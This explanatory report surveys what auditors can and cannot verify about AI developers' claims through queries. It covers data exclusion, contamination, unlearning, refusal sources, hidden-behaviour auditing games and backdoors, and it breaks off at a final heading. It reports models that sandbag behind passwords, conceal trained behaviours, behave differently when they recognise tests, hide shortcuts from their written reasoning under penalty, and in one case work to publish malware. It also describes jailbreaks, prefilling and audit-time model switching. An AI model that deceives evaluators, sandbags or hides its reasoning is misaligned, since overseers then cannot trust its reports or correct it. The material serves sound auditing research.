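The best query test for a copyrighted work is extraction, which means prompting the model to reproduce the text. But many opt-outs cover a website rather than a text, and a developer that obeyed a newspaper's opt-out may still have collected an article from another site that copied it. If the model reproduced a long passage of the article verbatim, that would refute the claim "we didn't train on this article" but not "we didn't collect data from this newspaper".

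The newspaper could test the second claim by showing a canary only to visitors that identify themselves as the developer's crawler. If the model later ranked the canary high, that would be strong evidence that the crawler's copy was in the training data. A low rank would be only weak evidence that the developer had stayed away from the site.

### Test questions

A developer that reports a benchmark score often says it removed the benchmark's questions from the training data. If the benchmark circulates as a file with its questions in arbitrary order, the order test described earlier can refute that claim, but the test can't detect training on a shuffled or reworded copy.

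A more general test compares the public questions with new ones written to the same specification. Suppose a model answers 90% of 500 public questions correctly and 80% of 500 new ones. Chance would produce a gap that large only a few times in a million, but the new questions might be harder. The tester can check by giving both sets to models whose training ended before the benchmark was published. If those models also score ten points lower on the new questions, the gap is not evidence that the public questions leaked.

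If there is no gap, the developer may still have trained on the questions. But the public score is then probably a fair measure of how the model does on similar new questions, which is what most benchmark readers want to know.

### Knowledge cutoffs

To test a claim that a model has no data from after June, an auditor can ask about July events that nobody could have predicted, such as the winners of 20 evenly matched games. A model that guesses will get 16 or more right only about 0.6% of the time. Scheduled events don't work, because the opening date of a July conference may appear in text from June. The auditor also has to rule out web search and a system prompt containing recent news as sources of the answers.

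If a developer states a training cutoff at the end of June, a model's wrong answers about July don't confirm it. People keep writing about an event for months afterwards, so a model trained on data up to the end of June will have seen much less about that June than about the June before. Its knowledge fades out gradually, often well before the true cutoff. Asking about events after the stated cutoff can therefore refute a date that is too early, but it can't distinguish an accurate one from one that is a few months too late.

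### Models trained without hazardous text

Claims that hazardous material was left out of training are harder to test because the developer usually removes the text to remove an ability, and the model may gain that ability from elsewhere. Controlled experiments show how a model behaves when the text has actually been removed.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text about dual-use biology. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons.

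The original test was easy to game. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, and the researchers had trained their unfiltered model only until it passed 50%. They made two stricter versions. One leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other, a cloze test, doesn't show the model the options and instead measures the probability it assigns to each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance on the cloze test, and their general knowledge didn't suffer. They also scored lower than the unfiltered model on the stricter multiple-choice questions, but higher than models treated with the best suppression methods.

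An API user should therefore ask open-ended questions in many wordings, and use jailbreaks to get past refusals. Correct, specific answers show that the model has the knowledge, but not which documents it came from. The cloze test requires log-probabilities for the answers.

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. One model, when asked about bone cysts, answered that they "are a type of bacteria". On medical text, the largest token-filtered model did only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30, presumably because much medical knowledge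 appears in documents on other subjects.

Unlike these researchers, customers of commercial models generally don't know exactly what was removed from the training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering had worked.

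### How fast the knowledge comes back

A model can score low on a subject because it refuses to answer, because it has undergone unlearning, or because it never learned the subject. An auditor who can fine-tune the model can better distinguish these cases by training it on the subject and measuring how quickly it improves. Refusal training and most unlearning methods leave much of the knowledge in the weights, so a little fine-tuning brings it back. A model that never learned the subject should improve more slowly because it has to learn it from the new data.

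O'Brien and colleagues note that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, can usually undo suppression methods applied after pretraining. Their filtered models were still resistant to relearning the material after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology papers. When they fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles unrelated to that biology, the suppressed models' scores on the hazardous questions quickly recovered, but the filtered models' scores didn't change. The unrelated articles could hardly have taught the suppressed models the answers, so the knowledge must have been there already.

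Rathi and Radford found a similar difference when they compared their filtered models with one treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representation of a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, the unlearned model needed 13 times fewer tokens than the token-filtered model to match an unfiltered one on medical text, but only 1.5 times fewer than the document-filtered model. The test therefore can't always distinguish unlearning from filtering.

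More recent work shows that slow relearning doesn't prove exclusion either. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data, but every 50 steps they adjusted the model to assign some of those documents a lower probability. The table shows how much medical text each of their roughly billion-parameter models needed before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model.

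| Training method | Use of the medical text | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | None | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | During unlearning only | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | Medical tokens hidden | 230,000 |
| DETER | Trained against throughout | 2,090,000 |

The model trained against medical documents was about 20 times slower to relearn than the one that had never seen them. A developer could use this method to produce a model that strongly resists relearning, but couldn't truthfully say that the documents played no part in training. Resistance to relearning is good evidence that a model lacks usable knowledge of a subject, which may be all a regulator cares about, but it doesn't establish why the knowledge is missing.

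The document-filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens of further training, roughly the length of a novel, while O'Brien and colleagues' models had not caught up after about 300 million. The studies used different models and subjects, and they also defined catching up differently. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which probably improves quickly as it picks up their style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues asked their models for specific facts. An auditor should therefore choose the test in advance and run it on comparison models with known training data.

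None of this works through an ordinary API, since the auditor has to change the weights. An auditor who has the weights can need fairly little compute. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' attacks took about 17 hours on two GPUs. Good training text is harder to get, and the questions and documents in WMDP reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce.

### Telling unlearned models from ignorant ones

One of O'Brien and colleagues' experiments suggests a test that needs only queries. They wrote 1,000 biology questions and included a passage containing the answer in each prompt. The unfiltered and filtered models both did well, but models treated with circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a subject, did badly.

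A model that can't use a plain passage on one subject, but can on others, has probably had that subject suppressed. This doesn't show that the developer trained on the data, because developers can also suppress a subject in a model trained without it. O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to models trained on filtered data, and the combination resisted attacks better than either method alone. A filter in front of the model could also cause the same failure.

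An unusually high loss on correct answers can be another clue that a model was unlearned. Models trained on filtered data still learn some medicine from the text that remains. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, filtering raised the loss on correct medical answers by 1.27, compared with an unfiltered model, and adding RMU raised it by 4.69. If a developer claims only to have filtered its data, a loss far above a filtered model's counts against that claim. To make the comparison, the auditor needs log-probabilities and a filtered model of similar size. A high loss also can't distinguish unlearning from training against the documents, since the DETER model's loss rose by 4.09.

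Refusals aren't a reliable sign of hidden knowledge. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions while answering others. The token-filtered model learned this better than the unfiltered one, refusing medical questions about twice as often. A model can evidently learn to refuse questions it couldn't have answered anyway.

### What Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking scores show

Moonshot has unusually good evidence for its claim that it removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company compared the released model with a version trained with that material included. On Moonshot's in-house hacking test, that version solved 90.5% of tasks and the released model solved 81%, as Constantin reported. The test asks the model to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and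 a short hint, and has three attempts at each task (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

This is the right comparison, but the scores suggest the test was small. Moonshot also reported 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3 and 85.7% for a DeepSeek model. If each score is the share of tasks solved, all four fit a test with 21 tasks, of which the models solved 19, 17, 7 and 18. Below 200 tasks, only multiples of 21 fit the scores. With 21 tasks, the drop from 90.5% to 81% is a difference of two tasks. Chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about a third of the time with 21 tasks, but less than 1% of the time with 210.

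Even if the drop is real, it supports only the claim that hacking data was left out of later training, not all training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so the company presumably didn't repeat K3's original pretraining. Maier reports that Moonshot removed security-related data from two later stages, mid-training (further training on selected text) and reinforcement learning. Whatever K3 had already learned about hacking could still be in the weights.

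The high remaining score doesn't refute the claim either. Moonshot kept its general coding tasks, and a model that gets much better at understanding and debugging software will probably get better at breaking it. By Moonshot's figures, the released model solved well over twice as many tasks as K3 even after the removal.

Moonshot published the weights in November 2026, so outsiders can now run their own hacking tests without depending on its API. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks. This confirms that K3.1 Pro is a capable hacker, which nobody disputed, but it doesn't show how much better the model would have been if it had been trained on the missing data.

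Outsiders can also compare K3.1 Pro with its parent, K3, whose weights are public. The British institute and its US counterpart tested K3 in July on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). According to TechInformed, K3 scored 32% and failed all 41 tasks that involved gaining full control through Chrome's JavaScript engine. Running the same test on K3.1 Pro would give an independent measure of how much its hacking ability improved between versions. However, any difference in scores would reflect all the new training, not just the effect of the removal.

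Relearning tests are less useful here than in the filtering experiments because K3.1 Pro has so little missing ability to recover. Reliably distinguishing a model that scores 81% from one that scores 90.5% takes about 160 tasks per model, and fine-tuning a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters takes far more than two GPUs.

The public weights may be more useful for looking at the data directly. An auditor could collect security write-ups and ordinary programming articles of the same age, and measure how much more probable each is under K3.1 Pro than under K3. A similar before-and-after comparison in the OLMo 2 experiment needed 87 matched pairs. If the security write-ups clearly gained more than the ordinary articles, that would count against Moonshot's claim. But if neither group gained, the auditor might have picked documents that Moonshot never used, and only Moonshot has the list of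 documents it trained on.

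## Can queries verify claims about safety training?

Developers also train models to behave well, and a statement about that training usually contains several claims. Suppose a developer announces: "We used reinforcement learning to teach our model to refuse requests for malware, and it refuses 99% of them." That covers three things:

- what the system does, which is to refuse 99% of such requests
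- what the model learned, if the refusals come from its weights and not from a filter or a system prompt
- how the developer trained it, which was with reinforcement learning

An outsider can check the refusal rate by sending requests for malware and counting refusals. But the replies often don't show whether a refusal came from the model's weights or a filter, and they rarely show which training method the developer used.

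### Measuring behaviour against a published specification

Some developers publish a specification, a document that sets out how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its own a constitution, and Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts its length at over 35,000 tokens. An auditor can test a model against such a document in four steps:

1. The auditor picks a rule and writes scenarios in which following it and breaking it would lead to visibly different replies.
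2. The auditor sends the scenarios to the endpoint and saves the replies.
3. A grader, usually another language model, judges whether each reply breaks the rule.
4. The auditor calculates the share of replies that break it, with a confidence interval.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used much the same procedure on 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each of which they had trained to misbehave in one of 14 ways, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions. For each copy, an automated system wrote scenarios meant to bring out the behaviour, and an AI grader scored the replies from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a score of 5 or more as showing the behaviour and calculated how often each copy showed it across 50 scenarios. All 56 copies showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

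Fifty scenarios are enough to show that a behaviour is present, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it occurs. If 40 of the 50 replies show it, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 67% to 89%. Narrowing the interval to about two percentage points either side would take about 1,500 scenarios.

Sending the same scenarios again helps less than one might expect, because replies to one scenario tend to resemble each other. If the auditor has $k$ scenarios with $m$ replies each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between replies to the same scenario, the test is worth only

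$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent replies. With 50 scenarios, 20 replies to each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 replies are worth about 95.

Graders make mistakes too. If a grader catches a share $s$ of real violations and wrongly flags a share $f$ of good replies, then a model with a true violation rate of $v$ will get an observed rate of

$$q = sv + f(1-v), \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

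A developer might truthfully claim that its model breaks a rule in 1% of replies. A grader that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of good replies would flag about 2.9% of all replies. An auditor who trusted the grader would report nearly three times the claimed rate, and more than two-thirds of the flags would be wrong.

The formula on the right corrects for this, but only if the auditor knows the grader's error rates precisely. An auditor who checked 100 good replies by hand and found two wrongly flagged would know only that the true rate of false flags is probably between about 0.5% and 7%. Having a person read every flagged reply is often easier, and a test of 1,000 replies would produce about 29 of them. That removes the false flags but doesn't find the violations the grader missed.

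The largest source of disagreement is probably the choice of prompts. A refusal rate depends on which requests are tested, and a model that refuses nearly every blunt request for malware may help with many disguised ones. If the developer got 99% on its own unpublished prompts and a customer gets 93% on different ones, both figures can be right. The auditor also needs to test harmless requests that look dangerous, because a model that refuses everything would score 100% on the harmful ones.

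The measured rate applies only to the endpoint tested, since the same model name can have quite different safety scores through different resellers.

### Where a refusal comes from

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists model training separately from safeguards that run while the model is in use and from account enforcement after launch. Any of these could stop a request for malware. Google initially gave the model, without the usual guardrails, to a group of trusted cyber defenders, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). If those users get answers that the public doesn't, public refusals are a poor guide to how the trained model would respond without safeguards. The same applies to Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which differ only in their safeguards.

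A customer can look for clues to whether a refusal comes from the model or a separate filter. A filter may return the same sentence every time, while a model's own refusals usually vary in wording. A reply that stops mid-sentence suggests that a second system was checking the output. A refusal that arrives much faster than a normal reply suggests that the request never reached the model.

None of these clues is reliable. A provider can train its model to refuse in one fixed sentence, or pass blocked requests to another model that writes a fresh refusal each time. Customers can often write their own system prompt, but they can't remove hidden text the provider places before it.

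Jailbreaks can provide evidence against the claim that a model's refusals come from its weights, but not for it. If a customer disguises a request for malware well enough to get it past the filter and the model writes the malware, the refusals didn't come reliably from the weights. The developer may still have trained the model to refuse, since trained refusals also fail against jailbreaks. If the disguised request gets a refusal, the filter may have detected it.

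It matters most whether refusals come from the weights or a filter when someone gets the model without the filter, such as a vetted customer, a company that hosts its own copy, or a thief who stole the weights. A developer with a good filter and no safety training could report an accurate refusal rate even though the model would help any of them with requests the filter would have blocked.

### Searching for a behaviour nobody has named

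Testing a model against a specification works only if the auditor knows what to look for. Researchers use auditing games to study the harder problem of finding behaviours the auditor doesn't know to look for. In these games, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another group tries to discover it.

In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the scoring system used to train it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which had only an API, did not. Only one team was limited to the API, which is a very small sample, so the result is weaker evidence that auditors need more than queries than people often assume. If exactly one team was going to fail for a reason unrelated to access, such as bad luck or less experience, there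 was a one in four chance that it would be the API team.

Sheshadri and colleagues could run far more audits because they replaced the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the model's behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any was right. The researchers had trained the models not to admit their behaviour, so asking them directly rarely worked.

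| What the agent could use | Access required | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | System prompts and user messages | 35.5% |
| Chat and prefilling | Control over how the reply begins | 51.6% |
| Chat and user-turn sampling | Control over the markers between turns | 53.2% |
| Chat and text completion | Control over the whole raw prompt | 58.0% |
| Chat and honesty steering | The model's internal activations | 22.3% |

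The three tools in the middle of the table get around the model's training by changing its role. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the reply and the model continues from there. In user-turn sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. In text completion, the model continues plain text that has no chat formatting. A model trained to hide something when it answers as an assistant may reveal it in these formats.

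One model, for example, gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, because the agent testing the model had no reason to pose as an Anthropic researcher. When the model was made to write the user's messages, it produced users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then claimed different employers and found the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model.

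The agent did better with these tools only when a second model wrote a wide variety of prompts for it. When it had to write its own, its success rate was between 34.5% and 35.0%, slightly lower than with chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, it never used the tool.

Sheshadri and colleagues class all three as black-box tools because none requires access to the weights. But all three need more control than an ordinary chat API provides, since the API adds the formatting itself. Customers of a closed model may therefore get a result closer to the 35.5% than the 58.0%.

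Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that auditors should be able to inspect a model's internals, because this can reveal harmful capabilities whatever setting the model is used in. AuditBench gives that argument only modest support. On one model sceptical of AI regulation, a tool that breaks the model's activations into interpretable features raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8, while prefilling with varied prompts raised it to 15. The gap may narrow as agents get better at using internal evidence, which the AuditBench researchers found too long and noisy for their agent to use without filtering.

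The 58.0% isn't comparable with the power of the statistical tests described earlier. Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so the study couldn't measure how often the agent would report one in a model without any. The agent was also allowed ten guesses per run, which made success easier, but a list of ten accusations with at most one correct would not be very persuasive to a developer.

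Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. They taught it each behaviour by training it on either example conversations or invented documents that described it behaving that way, then used one of two methods to train it not to confess. Using text completion, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs on the models trained on documents. On models trained on conversations and with the stronger anti-confession method, its average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An outsider who finds nothing wrong with a commercial model doesn't know which of these models it resembles more.

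The same design shows why replies rarely identify a training method. The researchers produced each behaviour with four different combinations of training, and a model's flattery looks much the same whichever combination they used. The models trained on documents did confess more readily, so the method had some effect on replies. But inferring the method from that effect requires comparison models, and for a commercial model only the developer could make them.

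### Deliberate underperformance

Developers sometimes reassure the public that a model can't do something dangerous, usually citing a low test score. The score could be misleading if the model is sandbagging, which means performing below its true ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and their collaborators tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging.

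One team trained five models. Two of them scored at least ten percentage points lower on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

This second team had the models themselves, which is far more than query access. In the first phase, it spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining internal activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three honest models. In a second phase, when it could also train the models, it classified two correctly. Flipping a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

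Query methods had mostly worked in a practice game with simpler models. They failed in the real game because the first team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's actual replies, so their wrong answers resembled a weak model's mistakes and showed no sign of deliberate underperformance. An auditor who doesn't know the password is very unlikely to include it in a query by accident.

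Training worked better than anything else the second team tried. Fine-tuning on a single correct worked example from the same test restored the sandbagging models to full performance. However, the training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be can still use this method without deciding whether the model was sandbagging. The method requires access to the weights or a fine-tuning interface.

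The game had only five models and one team of auditors, too few to establish a general detection rate. The first team trained the underperformance in directly, so the game represents a developer who sets out to deceive. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that started sandbagging on its own might be easier to catch, for example if it wrote down its reasons.

### When a model recognises a test

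Models can often tell a test from ordinary use, perhaps because the scenario is too neat or the stakes are implausibly high. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate will be too low.

The more often a model recognises tests and behaves better on them, the more an auditor will underestimate its failure rate. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of ordinary conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 29% of test prompts, the auditor will measure a failure rate of 1.4%, which is close enough for most purposes. If it recognises 95%, the auditor will measure 0.1%, a twentieth of the true rate.

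According to secondary accounts of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model showed signs of unspoken test awareness in 29% of transcripts. An API user can't count these cases, because nothing in the text reveals them. OpenAI uses the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about oversight or feedback outside the scenario a model has been given. It warns that this reasoning may not stay visible in what the model writes as training continues.

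Test awareness can also make behaviour worse. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 worked hard to publish malware on PyPI, a public site that programmers use to install Python software. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. An auditor who had seen it take the same action in a simulation might have dismissed the result as unrealistic.

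Outsiders can make tests harder for a model to recognise by using real requests. A customer can replay prompts from its own records, which will look exactly like ordinary use because that is where they came from. But such records contain few opportunities for a model to do something catastrophic, so tests for catastrophic behaviour have to use invented situations, which a model is most likely to recognise as tests.

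### The document recovered from Claude

Queries occasionally reveal something about how a developer trained a model. In late 2025, when a user, Richard Weiss, tried to get Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce its system prompt, some of its replies included a section called "soul_overview", part of a long text about Claude's character and values.

Weiss first suspected that the model had made it up, since earlier Claude models had often invented parts of their system prompts. Weiss then regenerated the reply ten times and got the same text each time, apart from one missing parenthesis (Willison, 2025).

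That was good evidence, for the same reason that a long extracted passage is good evidence of membership in the training data. When a model samples its words at random, a long invented passage should come out differently each time. The evidence is weaker if the sampling settings allow little randomness, because the model can then repeat an invented passage word for word.

Repetition alone couldn't show how the text had reached the model, though. A hidden system prompt would have produced the same ten replies, and so would a document leaked onto the web and included in the ordinary training data. Weiss concluded that Anthropic had used the text in training, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed this on December 2. Futurism quotes her as saying "we did train Claude on it", partly through supervised learning, where a model learns from examples. Anthropic published the full constitution in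 January.

Weiss learned much more through queries than most outsiders could, but it took an Anthropic employee to establish what the document was for. Weiss could recover the document only because Anthropic had trained the model on its text, which the model could memorise and repeat. Rewards and penalties are numbers used to adjust the weights, so they leave no passage for a user to extract.

### A penalty on written reasoning

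In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) disclosed a training error at Google that involved this kind of penalty. Google had been penalising a model for taking shortcuts, such as satisfying a test without solving the underlying problem. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in one training run Google accidentally applied the penalty to this written reasoning as well.

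A model can reduce such a penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's report. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had stopped using the reasoning to determine the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

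Outsiders had no evident way to discover any of this. The run was small and not part of any production model, so customers could not have queried the result. Even if Google had released the model, an auditor who judged its honesty by counting mentions of cheating would have concluded that it was improving. A more careful auditor could have compared the solutions with the reasoning and noticed that many shortcuts went unmentioned. But models may omit things from their reasoning for many reasons, and the evidence linking the change to the penalty came from the second run.

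Anthropic made similar mistakes with models that it did release. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward in about 8% of training episodes. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, or written reasoning.) The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. Customers could query those two models freely, but the public learned of the error from Anthropic's own report.

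Redwood Research's article also includes a guess that Claude models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do. It attributes this mainly to features of Anthropic's training other than these accidents. So even when outsiders notice a difference between two developers' models, they can't easily tell which part of the training caused it.

Outsiders may also not notice for months. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning shows. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet.

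Someone with access to the training system could have caught Anthropic's 8% error in an afternoon. Redwood Research suggests inspecting the reward function's input for 100 random examples. At an 8% error rate, the chance of seeing at least one faulty example is 99.98%. The article also describes an earlier error in Opus 4.6 that affected fewer than 0.01% of training episodes, which a sample of 100 would have had less than a 1% chance of catching. For errors that rare, Redwood suggests automatically changing only the written reasoning in a training example and checking whether the reward changes.

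## What can no number of queries establish?

Queries can miss rare failures, just as spot checks can miss rare training errors. Sending more queries lowers the highest failure rate that could have gone unnoticed, but never to zero. Other limits stay the same no matter how many queries an auditor sends.

### How much a clean record rules out

Suppose an auditor sends $n$ independent prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. With 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out any rate that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest rate left solves

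$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug researchers use it to estimate an upper limit for the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial had. After 3,000 queries without a failure, a model may still fail up to once in 1,000 requests, or a million times in a billion. Lowering that limit to one failure in a billion requests would take three billion queries without a failure.

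*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts. A run with no failures bounds the failure rate at 0.57%. The test is quite good at ruling out common failures, since a model that fails once in 100 requests would pass only 0.5% of the time. But a model that fails once in 1,000 requests would pass 59% of the time, and one that fails once in 10,000 would pass 95% of the time.

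The bound is also an upper limit, not an estimate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that if a model and its fine-tuned version each produce 2,000 clean runs, nobody can tell from those runs which fails less often. The paper proposes adjusting the model's token scores to make failures more common, then working back to the normal rate, which someone who can only send text can't do.

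More importantly, the bound applies to an average over the kind of prompts the auditor sampled. An average of one failure in 1,000 could mean that every user runs a small risk, or that the model fails every time for one user in 1,000. If the auditor writes only in English, even three billion queries won't reveal that a model fails on every request in Welsh. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar test set with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The test prompts may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks for comparison.

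An auditor can learn more from a small sample by estimating how likely each prompt is to cause a failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful reply, then extrapolated from the highest probabilities. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. However, most of their experiments relied on log-probabilities, and the method assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

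### Behaviour behind a secret trigger

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger, like the password in the sandbagging game. If the trigger is a random string of 20 letters, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities. An auditor testing a billion per second would need about 600 billion years to try them all.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that even well-chosen queries can't always reveal a backdoor. Their theorem concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, such as loans to approve or refuse. A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that whoever holds a secret key can slightly alter any input and get the answer they want. Without the key, even an auditor who can query both the original and the backdoored version has no feasible way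 to find an input on which they differ.

The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most modern cryptography depends on them. The theorem doesn't apply to an auditor with unlimited time, who could try every input.

A second result covers auditors who can inspect the weights, but it applies to far fewer models:

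| What the auditor has | Where an undetectable backdoor is possible | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Weights and training data | Two kinds of simple network with one hidden layer of random features | Certain problems about high-dimensional grids (lattices), or about finding faint patterns in a few of many variables (sparse PCA), are hard |

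For other classifiers, someone with the weights might notice that the trainer had added something, but still couldn't find an input that triggered it.

Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove either result for language models. The query result probably carries over, because it doesn't depend on how the original model works. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the weights result to language models, but only if training ends with an extra step that disguises how the network works. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) conjectures that such backdoors are undetectable in modern networks trained in the usual way, but does not prove it.

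Some backdoors lack this protection. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned training examples. A defender can run the same training procedure on those examples, so if they are enough to teach the model which inputs are triggers, they are enough to teach the defender too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked reliably and resisted reconstruction.

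That is reassuring for someone who has the weights and plenty of labelled examples of the trigger, but an API user usually has neither. Kaneko's result also doesn't cover a developer who edits the weights directly or tampers with the randomness used in training. These theorems mean that queries could refute a developer's claim that its model has no backdoor, but can't confirm it. They aren't evidence that any commercial model has one.

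### Replies given only to the auditor

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles with software designed to cheat on US emissions tests, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015) describes how the software detected when a test was under way and switched on emissions controls that were off in regular use, so repeating the laboratory test would only have produced more clean results.

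An API provider can cheat in the same way by sending the auditor's requests to the genuine model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. The auditor's replies then come from exactly the distribution that an honest provider's would, so for any statistical test

$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{switching}) = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{honest}) = \text{false positive rate}$$

A test with a 5% false positive rate will flag this provider 5% of the time, whether it uses a hundred queries or a billion. If the provider fails to recognise some of the auditor's queries, the test regains some power, but the auditor needs the much larger samples that partial substitution requires. A model that recognises tests can mislead an auditor in a similar way without its provider's help.

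*Trust from afar*, a workshop paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, measures how many queries an auditor needs to detect fine-tuned, compressed and backdoored copies of GPT-2, as well as a responder that adapts its behaviour to the test. The choice of test prompts, or challenges, mattered more than how the model had been changed. One responder that switched models could pass challenges made of repeated tokens, but a single mixed challenge exposed it. A backdoored copy passed every ordinary kind of challenge, but one query designed with the trigger in mind caught it.

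Those results are encouraging only if the auditor knows what to look for. The responder that failed the mixed challenge had a weakness in how it handled prompts, but a provider that recognises the auditor's account can ignore the prompts. The paper concludes that no statistical test can, on its own, rule out switching at audit time. The experiments used only GPT-2, but the equation shows that this conclusion holds for a model of any size.

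A provider can also serve the genuine model to everyone during the audit and replace it the next day. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) notes that the auditor can repeat the questions, but this catches only a provider whose answers to them have changed. Fingerprints don't solve the problem either, because a provider that knows what a test measures can imitate the expected pattern. Bruckner also considers this threat.

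### Histories that leave no trace

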